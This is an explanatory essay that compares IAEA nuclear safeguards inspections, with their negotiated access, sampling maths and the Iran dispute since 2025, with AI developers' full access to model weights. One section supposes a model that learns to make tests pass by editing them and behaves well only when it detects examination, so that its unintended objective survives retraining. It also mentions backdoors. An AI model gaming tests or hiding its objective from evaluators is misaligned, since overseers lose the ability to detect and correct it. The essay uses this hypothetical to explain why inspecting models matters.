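# Negotiated access to inspected states and full access to AI model weights

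## What do a nuclear inspector and an AI developer each get to see?

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, see only the rooms, records and measurement points at nuclear plants that the state has agreed to show them. The developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model keeps the model as a file on its own computers and can read every number in it. Yet governments rely on the inspectors' conclusions about other states, while a developer may be unable to say how its model will behave in a situation nobody has tested.

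*A Day in the Life of a Nuclear Safeguards Inspector* (Musoke-Zawedde and Nicula-Golovei) describes the work from the inspectors' side. A team of two to ten people clears the plant's security, meets the operator and representatives of the state, and settles the day's agenda with them. After reading the plant's accounts of its nuclear material, the team goes in with the operator for four to six hours of work in protective clothing. The inspectors check the IAEA's surveillance cameras and examine its seals for tampering. At the pond where the plant keeps its used fuel, one inspector stands on a bridge and identifies fuel assemblies (the bundles of rods that go into a reactor) through a camera, while a colleague compares them with what the plant reported. If they want a closer look at an assembly, they ask the operator to move it. They also wipe surfaces with cotton swipes, and laboratories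 later search the dust for traces of nuclear material. An AI developer can examine any part of a model at any time, without an escort or an agreed agenda.

### What the inspectors verify

Kristine Madden, an IAEA evaluator, defines safeguards in *Viewpoint* as technical measures for verifying that nuclear material in peaceful activities does not go into weapons. Their legal basis is a safeguards agreement, which is binding between a state and the IAEA, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards legal framework*. The state declares what kinds of nuclear material it has, how much, where, and for what purpose, and the IAEA independently checks the declaration.

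The basic method resembles stocktaking. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors count items such as fuel rods or containers of uranium powder, measure some of their properties, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's books. They also compare the plant with the design the state submitted. Georgia Tech gives the example of a country expanding its centrifuge halls, where machines enrich uranium. The expansion would be a warning sign even if every container on the books were in its place.

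In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. That is just over two per location on average, so most locations have no inspector present for most of the year. Equipment covers part of the gap. In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

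Inspectors look for diversion, which a 2022 paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) defines as using, for a purpose the agreement prohibits, nuclear material that is under a peaceful-use commitment. That purpose is usually making nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. Inspectors cannot observe this use directly by taking stock of the material. They can establish that eight fuel assemblies are missing from a pond, but somebody then has to find out whether the assemblies went to a weapons workshop or a clerk made a mistake.

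A state that has signed an agreement may still have a reason to cheat. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, and keep the right to nuclear energy and to trade in the equipment and material for it (IAEA Safeguards Glossary, 2022). A government that fears a neighbour and wants a bomb would put that trade at risk by saying so, but if it hides the work, it may get the bomb and keep the trade.

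Governments have hidden nuclear activity from inspectors. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* describes two cases. Iraq built nuclear facilities before the 1991 Gulf War and never declared them, so inspectors were looking elsewhere. In 1992, the IAEA discovered that North Korea had diverted plutonium at a declared reactor and had hidden the activity while inspectors were there.

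The IAEA separates these two problems in its annual conclusions. For some states it concludes only that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. To conclude that all nuclear material did, it must be satisfied that the state has nothing undeclared. It drew this "broader conclusion" for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63, according to an EU statement to the agency's board (EU 2026). An unfinished evaluation is not an accusation, and the agency does not presume that a particular state is cheating when it carries out routine inspections.

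### What the developer holds

A current AI model is a neural network, a very large formula that turns an input, such as a question in English, into an output. The weights are the numbers in that formula, which are set during training and then stay the same whatever a user types. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it turns a particular input into an output.

A single unit of such a network can show the difference between weights and activations. Suppose it receives two numbers, multiplies the first by a weight of 0.5 and the second by a weight of −1, and adds the results. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on as its activation, and otherwise it passes on zero. For the inputs 2 and 3, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the activation is 0. With the same weights, the inputs 8 and 3 give a sum of 4 − 3 = 1, so the activation is 1.

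Large models have billions of weights, and the output of one unit feeds into many others. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's disk. A person reading one weight per second would need about 2,200 years to get through them, though programs can do the reading instead. The developer has all the weights, but activations exist only for inputs that somebody has run, and nobody can run every possible input.

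No one writes the weights by hand. Training starts from more or less random numbers. The model produces an output for an example, a formula scores how bad the output is (the loss), and the training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. The program repeats this calculation over an enormous number of examples. A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of existing text, then, in further rounds, to produce answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks.

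The developer chooses the training examples, the scoring and the overall shape of the network, but not what any particular weight will represent. A nuclear inspector can compare a plant with its blueprint, but the developer has no blueprint of the finished model's inner workings. It has only a description of the untrained network and a record of how it was trained.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets an examiner enter inputs and see the outputs. White-box access lets the examiner also inspect the model's weights, activations and gradients, and fine-tune it, which means training it further. Grey-box access falls between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers material such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. The developer normally has all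 of these kinds of access.

Methods can also be black-box or white-box. A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, even if the person using it has access to the weights. A white-box method also uses the weights or activations. To compare developers with inspectors, it helps to divide white-box access into read access and access to modify. Read access lets the developer see all weights and activations. Access to modify lets the developer copy, rerun, edit or retrain the model, and inspectors have no comparable power over a state.

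A developer can read a model's weights and activations without understanding them. Interpretability research tries to work out what they represent and what they do. Casper and colleagues argue that interpretability tools can give stronger assurance about a system's knowledge and capabilities than its outputs alone can. That assurance depends on interpreting the model correctly, though, and a wrong interpretation of an activation can go unnoticed.

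### Why a developer would inspect its own model

A company needs to inspect an AI model it made because training adjusts the weights according to how the outputs score, and many different settings of the weights can produce the same score.

Suppose a model learns to write computer programs and scores well whenever its program passes a set of tests. Training may give it a tendency to write correct programs, or a tendency to do whatever makes the tests pass. As long as a correct program is the only way to pass, both tendencies produce the same behaviour and the same score, so scoring doesn't favour the one the developer wanted. The model's behaviour will depend on which tendency it has once it gets a chance to edit the tests. A model with the second tendency has an objective that its developer did not intend. "Objective" here means an outcome that the model's behaviour tends to bring about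 across many circumstances, and doesn't imply that the model is conscious or has wishes.

Such a model might also behave differently under test. Some of the difference could be innocent, because test questions are often tidier than real ones and a model responds to whatever is in its input. Safety researchers worry about a model that has an unintended objective and can tell from its input that someone is examining it. Developers retrain models that misbehave in tests, so good behaviour in tests would help such an objective survive. The effect would resemble North Korea's concealment at its reactor, but it could arise without anyone ordering it.

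Good scores are compatible with an unintended objective, so developers have reason to check for one, but the argument does not show how often such objectives arise.

More testing of the same kind may not settle the question. Casper and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. They judge black-box methods unreliable for finding failures that typical test sets miss, such as backdoors, which are responses that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They add that a developer who knows the tests in advance can change a model's output on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

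### Permission, recognition and independence

An inspection can fall short because the inspector is not allowed to look, cannot tell what it is seeing, or has a stake in the answer. These failures need different remedies, and "access" is too vague a term to cover them all.

Nuclear inspectors who know how to measure uranium still need a state's permission to reach it, and the state can withdraw that permission. Iran announced on 28 June 2025 that it had ended its cooperation with the IAEA, and it removed surveillance cameras and other monitoring devices from its centrifuge halls, according to Georgia Tech. Nearly a year later, the agency had still been unable to inspect the Iranian facilities affected by the war of June 2025, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). As a result, the IAEA could draw no conclusion for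 2025 about material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities, according to the EU statement of the same month.

The IAEA trains its inspectors to recognize what they are looking at. The American radio station WMRA (2015) reported on the final exam of a class of inspectors, who received the inventory of a fictional facility and had to verify 12 unmarked items and establish how much plutonium each contained. Not everything in the exercise was what it seemed, but the questions could be answered because plutonium gives off radiation that instruments can detect, whoever owns it. Used fuel in a pond also gives off a blue glow, which inspectors look for through a special viewing device, according to an IAEA account of their work.

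Nobody has an equally dependable instrument for detecting an unintended objective in a model. A weight of 0.5 looks the same in a harmless model as in a dangerous one, and its effect depends on the other weights. A developer can therefore look at the relevant weights without knowing they are relevant.

An inspector is independent when its conclusions are not influenced by the interests of whoever stands to lose from them. The IAEA is a separate organisation from the governments whose plants it visits. An AI developer's position is more mixed. It is separate from the model it examines and has good reasons to want to know about flaws, but it also has a product to release, and a clean result is worth money to it. Casper and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Raji and others, list independence and level of access as separate limitations of audits. They observed in early 2024 that developers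 mostly evaluated their proprietary or unreleased systems in-house and disclosed methods and outcomes selectively. Some companies invited outside auditors, who were more independent but generally got only black-box access.

Nuclear inspectors are limited mainly by what they are allowed to see. A trained team with the right equipment can usually identify what is in a container of plutonium, but it can't test a container that nobody has shown it. An AI developer has access to the whole model and mainly has trouble recognizing what is in it. The question is how much inspectors can learn from partial access to things they understand, and how much full access helps a developer that cannot yet interpret what it sees.

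## How do safeguards agreements limit inspectors' access?

Most of the states that the IAEA inspects have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all their nuclear material in peaceful use under verification. These agreements follow the model in IAEA document INFCIRC/153. Most of these states also have an Additional Protocol, based on a later model, INFCIRC/540 of 1997. The protocol requires them to declare more and lets inspectors visit more places. Both models appear in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of treaty documents. Much of the text of both models concerns what inspectors may not do without the state's agreement.

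### Inspections under the comprehensive agreement

When its agreement takes effect, a state sends the IAEA an initial report of all its nuclear material. The IAEA checks the report through ad hoc inspections (paragraph 71). At this stage, inspectors may go to any location where the report or their own inspections indicate that nuclear material is present. They may also make ad hoc inspections to identify material before it leaves the state or when it enters.

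The state and the IAEA then work out Subsidiary Arrangements, which set the detailed rules for each plant. The state gives the IAEA the plant's design, including its layout and the route nuclear material takes through it. The IAEA uses the design to select "strategic points", where measurements, seals and cameras should together provide all the information needed for safeguards under normal conditions. Once the arrangements name these points, inspectors on routine inspections (paragraph 72) have access only to these points and to the plant's records (paragraph 76(c)).

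At a factory that makes reactor fuel, for example, the points might include the scale where uranium powder arrives, the store, and the door through which finished rods leave. An inspector who notices a locked workshop off the corridor has no right to enter it during a routine inspection. The IAEA may separately send inspectors to check that the plant matches its design, but only in cooperation with the state (paragraph 48). The restriction suits routine inspections, which verify what the state has declared, but is poorly suited to finding something the state left out.

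Special inspections (paragraph 73) go beyond the routine inspection effort or the agreed locations. The IAEA may call for one to check a state's report of an unusual incident, or when the state's information and explanations are not enough for the agency to do its job. The IAEA and the state must first consult, and the IAEA then gains access to additional places "in agreement with the State" (paragraph 77).

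If the state and the IAEA cannot agree, the question can go to the IAEA's board, on which 35 governments sit, and then to a tribunal of three arbitrators. The board can call on the state to grant access immediately, without waiting for the arbitrators, if it decides that access is essential and urgent (paragraph 18). If the board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone into weapons, it can report the state to the UN Security Council (paragraph 19). The state has no right to take that finding to arbitration, and the board doesn't have to show that the state diverted anything. A state can therefore keep inspectors out of a building, but the board can hold the refusal against it without knowing what is inside.

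### How long inspectors stay, and who they are

INFCIRC/153 caps the time that inspectors may spend on routine inspections. The caps depend on how much material a plant holds or handles in a year, whichever is greater, in a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one "effective kilogram". For uranium enriched to 1% or more, meaning that at least 1% of it is the readily fissionable isotope uranium-235, the formula is:

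effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment²

A tonne of reactor fuel enriched to 4% counts as 1.6 effective kilograms (1,000 × 0.04²), while a tonne of uranium enriched to 60% counts as 360 effective kilograms.

A plant with five effective kilograms or less gets at most one routine inspection a year. At a larger reactor the ceiling is 50 inspector-days a year, where an inspector-day is one person on site for up to eight hours. For larger plants, other than reactors and sealed stores, that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling is:

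inspector-days per year = 30 × √(effective kilograms)

The ceiling at such a plant never falls below 450 inspector-days. A plant with 400 effective kilograms may receive up to 600 inspector-days and one with 1,600 up to 1,200, so quadrupling the material only doubles the ceiling. Within these ceilings, the IAEA must still keep inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. For the larger plants, the model agreement ties that minimum to "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where declared material is and how much there is (paragraph 79).

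The state usually knows when inspectors are coming. For routine inspections, the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice at non-reactor plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week at most others (paragraph 83). The notice names the inspectors, the plants and the period of the visit. The IAEA may carry out some routine inspections unannounced, choosing them at random, but where practicable it tells the state the general periods in which to expect them (paragraph 84). During the talks on the Additional Protocol, the United States told other governments that even an "unannounced" inspection came with two hours' warning in practice.

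A state can also reject proposed inspectors. The IAEA's director general sends it each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to accept or decline (paragraph 85). Under the Additional Protocol, however, an inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects within three months. Under either text, state representatives may accompany inspectors as long as they do not delay or impede them.

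Once inside, inspectors may examine records, make their own measurements, check the plant's instruments and watch the operator take samples. They may not operate the plant or direct its staff (paragraph 87), so they must ask the operator if they want a fuel assembly moved.

### What the Additional Protocol opens up

The discovery of Iraq's undeclared plants led governments to negotiate the Additional Protocol. A state with a protocol must describe every building on its nuclear sites and supply a map. It must also declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, workshops that make items such as centrifuge tubes, uranium mines, exports of specialised equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can then check far more of what they learn elsewhere against the state's declarations.

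Article 4 of the protocol bars the IAEA from checking the information in a state's declaration "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors cannot simply visit every address listed. The IAEA calls these visits complementary access, and each one must serve one of the purposes the protocol allows for that kind of place.

| Place | Permitted purpose | What inspectors may do there |
|---|---|---|
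| Any place on a nuclear site | Check, selectively, that there is no undeclared material or activity | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
| Declared mines, ore plants, and holdings of raw, exempted or waste material | Check, selectively, that there is no undeclared material or activity | Look around, count items, measure and sample material, read records of its quantity and origin, take environmental samples |
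| A plant that the state says it has decommissioned | Confirm that it is out of use | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals |
| Declared research sites, workshops and imported equipment away from nuclear sites | Resolve a question or inconsistency in the state's information | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, read production and shipping records |
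| Any other location that the IAEA names | Resolve a question or inconsistency in the state's information | Take environmental samples first, and look around and measure radiation only if the samples leave the question open |

The protocol lets the IAEA take environmental samples (air, water, soil, plants or wipes from surfaces) at any location it chooses. This is the protocol's biggest departure from the older agreement, under which inspectors mostly went where there was declared material. When inspectors use this right, they can at first only take samples, and they can look more widely only if the results don't settle the matter.

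The protocol also makes allowances for states that cannot let inspectors in. If a state cannot give access to a declared workshop or laboratory away from a nuclear site, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA by other means. If the IAEA picked the location, the state may offer sampling at an adjacent place. No such clause covers the buildings on a nuclear site. A workshop may be private property, which a government cannot always enter on demand, and Argentina warned during the negotiations that gaining access to private property might take more than 24 hours.

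Safeguards agreements also limit which instruments inspectors can use. Before inspectors use a new technique in most places, the IAEA has to show that it works, put it to the agency's board, and consult the state. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), a study of the committee that drafted the protocol, reports that Germany pressed for the board's involvement because the protocol would send inspectors to many sites with no nuclear material. The committee understood the board's agreement to mean that no member objected, so the IAEA doesn't need a formal vote, but governments can still stop a method before inspectors use it.

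### The argument over two hours

How much notice inspectors had to give was one of the most disputed points in the drafting. The IAEA's staff first proposed that inspectors already on a site need not give any. They argued that it would be unreasonable to make an inspector visiting a control room wait 24 hours to see what is behind a door, but that a rarely opened adjacent building might call for some warning.

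Several governments wanted much more notice. Egypt proposed at least 48 hours everywhere, and Syria and Saudi Arabia at one point argued for 48 or even 72. Rosenthal and colleagues say one reason for many of the proposals was that the officials escorting inspectors might not themselves have access to a building with no nuclear material in it. Longer notice would also help a state that had something to hide.

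In IAEA field trials, inspectors asked at very short notice to see places on sites they were already visiting, and in 34 of 35 cases they got in within 15 minutes. The trials showed that keys and escorts were rarely an obstacle. But the states had presumably volunteered, so the trials are little evidence of how quickly inspectors would get in if a state wanted to stall.

The committee settled on at least 24 hours' advance notice in general, and two hours for places on a site that inspectors are already visiting. In exceptional circumstances, the notice can be shorter than two hours. Japan understood this to mean something like "hot pursuit", while the IAEA's staff wanted it to cover cases where an inspector sees something puzzling and asks for an explanation. Under the text, the IAEA decides when circumstances are exceptional.

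### One request, from notice to result

A hypothetical example shows how these rules combine. A state has declared a workshop in an industrial district, away from any nuclear site, that makes rotor tubes, the fast-spinning cylinders inside enrichment centrifuges. Another government's export report then lists more centrifuge parts going to the country than the workshop's declared output can explain.

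Before asking for access, the IAEA tells the state about the inconsistency and gives it a chance to explain. It can ask for access first only if the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, and even then it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain. Suppose the state says that a customer cancelled an order, but the documents don't support this.

The IAEA now sends written notice at least 24 hours ahead. The notice gives the reason for the visit and lists what the inspectors intend to do: look around the workshop, take wipe samples, measure radiation and read the production and shipping records. The inspectors arrive during working hours, and officials accompany them. If the state has asked for precautions to protect the design of the tubes, it arranges them with the IAEA.

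The inspectors compare the number of tubes in the records with the number of parts the exporter reported, and laboratories examine the wipes. Uranium in the dust would be hard to explain in a workshop that supposedly handles only metal tubes. If the owner's legal rights prevent the state from admitting inspectors, the state has to offer another way to answer the question, perhaps by showing inspectors the missing parts somewhere else.

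Within 60 days of the visit, the IAEA tells the state what activities it carried out (Article 10). It reports its findings on the inconsistency as soon as possible, and within 30 days of establishing them. Once a year it gives the state the overall conclusions from its work under the protocol. The state therefore learns a good deal about what the inspectors suspected and how they investigated it, although the IAEA would have found it hard to get the answer any other way.

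### Managed access

Precautions to protect the design of the tubes would fall under managed access (Article 7), which covers arrangements that protect sensitive information during a visit. A state can request these arrangements to prevent the spread of information that would help others make nuclear weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The arrangements must still let the IAEA do what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities, and to resolve any question about the state's declaration.

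The drafting record shows that states wanted to protect different secrets. Germany was worried about centrifuge technology. It recalled agreeing with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands in the late 1950s to keep that technology classified, and called the agreement one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever. In this view, an inspector who learns how a good centrifuge works is a proliferation risk. Belgium asked for physical security arrangements to be protected. Germany gave the example of site maps that nobody may take off the premises. Australia added that these measures may be especially strict in tense regions and that an inspector seldom needs to know them.

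Some proposed exceptions were so broad that they would have defeated the rule. Germany suggested letting states protect "classified" information, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then label whatever it wanted as classified. "National security" had the same problem because it could mean almost anything. The United States argued for a short list of reasons, drawing on its experience of managed access in arms control inspections with the former Soviet Union. It had found that sensitive information could be kept safe while inspectors still got the assurance they needed. The committee left out both "classified" and "national security".

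This still left open who would judge a particular case. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the state decides what counts as a commercial secret, for example, while the IAEA decides which activities are necessary. Greece wanted the text to state the IAEA's authority explicitly, but the chairman replied that everybody already understood it that way. This understanding matters because a state that could decide both questions could cover up anything. But it is in the meeting record, not the article, and a state in a dispute might prefer to argue from the article's wording alone.

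Germany raised a more basic objection to the proviso: it is impossible in practice to determine that something is absent. The IAEA's staff replied that they did not claim to do this for a whole country, but that it should be possible at a specific location. The final text requires credible assurance, which is less than proof. This seems achievable for a single building, because inspectors can search a hall of known size with instruments that detect uranium, and they can still search most of the hall if one machine is covered with a cloth.

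Managed access can still be difficult in practice. States may tell the IAEA in advance where they expect to need it, and participants in the field trials did so easily, but states are not required to. The record contains no guidance on how a state and the inspectors should negotiate precautions for a building with only two hours' notice.

### The American exception

The United States set out precautions in a Subsidiary Arrangement to its protocol, which it sent to the Senate with the other papers in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). Those papers describe the arrangement as covering only some of the measures the country intends to use. The listed measures include shrouding sensitive equipment, logging off computers and restricting the samples that inspectors may take. A shroud hides a machine's shape but not its presence. Restrictions on sampling deprive inspectors of more information,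 because a wipe can carry traces of work that staff would not disclose.

Under a national security exclusion, the United States can also refuse to apply the protocol at all where doing so would give inspectors access to activities of direct national security significance, or to related places and information. It alone decides when to use the exclusion. A separate clause lets it use managed access for national security reasons, a ground the committee had kept out of the model protocol.

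States without nuclear weapons have neither option. The difference follows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows the United States to have nuclear weapons and does not require it to accept safeguards. The IAEA knows and accepts that the country has undeclared nuclear material and activities, including some at civil locations. The United States volunteered for inspections mainly to show other countries that accepting them would not put them at a commercial disadvantage. It considered this offer critical to winning over Germany and Japan. Inspections in the United States can test procedures and share the burden, but they cannot be expected to reveal a secret American bomb programme.

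### How many states have accepted what

In mid-2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to an IAEA report, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol in force. All but six of those 144 had comprehensive agreements. The six were India and the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons. The status list in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* still shows 144 states with a protocol in force at the end of 2025, and another 12 that had signed one but not brought it into force. Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia were parties to the treaty but had no safeguards agreement in force.

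The protocol affects what the IAEA can conclude about a state as well as where its inspectors can go. According to the IAEA, 31 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol received only the narrower of its two conclusions for 2024, which is about declared material.

The IAEA drew no conclusion for another 15 states. These had kept the original 1974 version of a "small quantities protocol", which simplifies safeguards for countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA's board decided in 2005 that this version was a weakness in the safeguards system. These states may well have nothing to inspect, but the IAEA cannot establish that with the access it has.

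### Iran since June 2025

Iran signed an Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003 but is one of the 12 signatories that never brought theirs into force. Inspectors there have to rely on the comprehensive agreement, which lacks the protocol's right to complementary access.

The present dispute began before the war. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several undeclared locations. That account comes from an IAEA report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The day after the vote, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and on 22 June the United States struck three of them. The IAEA stopped verification when the attacks started and withdrew all its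 inspectors for safety reasons at the end of the month.

Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear*, recounts from a Reuters report that Iran told the IAEA on 12 June about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and that inspectors were due there the next day. The bombing prevented the visit. No inspector has ever seen the plant, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or what condition it is in.

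Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July 2025. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, responded that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. On 9 September the two sides nevertheless signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspections, notifications and safeguards at all of Iran's declared facilities. INFCIRC/153 allows for something similar when a state concludes that unusual circumstances require further limits on access. The state and the IAEA must then promptly make arrangements that still let the agency do its job (paragraph 76(d)).

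Iran took no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement, according to an IAEA report from that November (described in Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Inspectors did return to Iran during the autumn, and Grossi told the board on 19 November that they had visited many of the facilities the attacks had not affected (IAEA, 2025). The next day the board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

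A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear facilities came under attack again. By November 2026 access had narrowed further. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to any other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The facilities they could not visit included the three enrichment plants at the centre of Iran's programme, which the 2025 strikes had destroyed or badly damaged.

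The main concern is a stock of uranium that the IAEA can no longer locate. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% when the attacks began on 13 June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Weapons use uranium enriched to about 90%. If enriched further, the stock would be enough for ten nuclear weapons by the IAEA's measure. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, but it has not been able to check. It has therefore lost continuity of knowledge over the material, and a report quoted in Washington Examiner's *IAEA's inability to enter Iran blocks oversight of nuclear program* calls for this to be corrected "with the utmost urgency".

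Iran blames the American and Israeli attacks for the limits on inspectors' access. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the board that safe access to the damaged sites was "materially impossible". The foreign ministry went further, saying that what others call non-compliance is a result of the attacks. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the 2025 law cited both safety and the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks. The record on condemnation is less clear-cut than Iran suggests. Grossi told the board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, although he did not single out the attackers in the passage that the November report summarises.

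The safety argument has some force, but it explains only part of Iran's conduct. The IAEA itself withdrew its staff in June 2025 and accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. However, Iran has also withheld updated reports on its nuclear material, which it could send without letting inspectors into damaged buildings. Paragraph 68 of INFCIRC/153 requires a special report without delay when an unusual incident may have caused a serious loss of material. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, gave a different reason in September 2026, when he said that his country was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. That position treats access as something to trade, which the safeguards agreement does not allow for.

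On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to The Straits Times, the referral formally rests on the June 2025 finding about undeclared sites, though it also cites a June 2026 resolution that told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. The Arms Control Association dates the non-compliance finding to the June 2026 resolution and ties it to the closed sites. The Security Council is not expected to do much, because Russia and China can veto any sanctions. An analyst at the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

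In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said that a lack of cooperation from Iran had left it unable to rule out diversion of uranium, but it did not accuse Iran of diverting any. The agency asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, and its board was due to discuss the request the following week.

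## How can nuclear inspectors detect cheating with limited access?

Inspectors can learn a lot from a small part of a nuclear programme, even if the government has forged its labels and records, because governments cannot change how fast plutonium decays.

### The physics that inspectors rely on

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, according to the IAEA's glossary. These two isotopes (forms of an element whose atoms differ in mass) behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so ordinary chemistry barely changes their proportions. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, so a speck of uranium that contains 5% uranium-235 has been through an enrichment plant somewhere. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so a container of it must have come from a reactor.

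Inspectors can also work out when a plant extracted its plutonium. Extraction from used fuel, called reprocessing, strips out other elements, including americium. One isotope in the purified plutonium, plutonium-241, then slowly turns into americium-241. Half of it does so in 14.35 years, so after t years:

share of plutonium-241 turned into americium = 1 − (1/2)^(t / 14.35)

One year after plutonium is purified, 4.7% of its plutonium-241 has decayed into americium-241. The share is 9.2% after two years and 13.5% after three. A chemist who measures the americium in a sample can therefore calculate roughly when the plant purified the plutonium. If two samples give different dates, the plant ran at least twice, even if its books record a single run.

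### How much material is enough for a bomb

Inspectors must decide how small a loss they need to detect. The IAEA bases this on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% that the IAEA can no longer locate in Iran contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235. That is just over ten significant quantities, which is the basis for the agency's figure of ten weapons.

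A bomb can contain less than a significant quantity, which includes an allowance for material lost during manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium.

Inspectors must also detect cheating quickly. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days. Pure compounds such as plutonium oxide would take one to three weeks, used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three months to a year. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists lists the agency's matching detection goals as one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. A state that took plutonium metal could therefore finish the components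 before the IAEA's deadline for detecting the loss. The agency may allow itself more time in states where it has concluded there is no undeclared material.

### Checking 20 cans out of 100

Suppose a store holds 100 sealed cans, each declared to contain 0.8 kg of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kg empties ten of them and refills them with something of the same weight. An inspector measures 20 cans at random and can recognise any falsified ones among them.

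The inspector misses the theft only if all ten falsified cans are among the 80 left unchecked. The chance that the first is among them is 80/100. Given that, the chance for the second is 79/99, and so on down to 71/91 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.095, so the inspector finds at least one falsified can with a probability of about 90%. For N items, of which D are false and n are checked, the formula is:

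detection probability = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N.

To plan an inspection, the IAEA works in the other direction. It chooses an acceptable probability of missing the theft, β, and calculates how many items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

D is the smallest number of items a state would have to falsify to get a significant quantity. In this store, that is 8 kg ÷ 0.8 kg = 10. With β set at 0.1, the formula gives 20.6, which the agency rounds up to 21. That is one more can than in the example, partly because the planning formula approximates the exact one, as Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*.

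A store of 1,000 such cans would need 206 checks for the same assurance if the state still had to falsify only ten, so the inspector has to check about a fifth of the cans however large the store is. Sampling works less well when each can holds a lot of plutonium. If one can held the whole 8 kg, the state would need to falsify only that one, and checking 20 out of 100 would find it just 20% of the time. According to *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017), the IAEA's plans also assume that every item in a group originally held the same amount. In a real store, where amounts vary, a state could pick the fullest cans and falsify fewer of them.

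A state could instead take half the plutonium from each of 20 cans. A random sample of 20 would then include at least one of these cans more than 99% of the time, but a half-full can is harder to recognise than an empty one. The IAEA calls this kind of removal a partial defect, or a bias defect if only a small fraction is missing. Inspectors therefore make quick checks on many items and slower, more precise measurements on a few.

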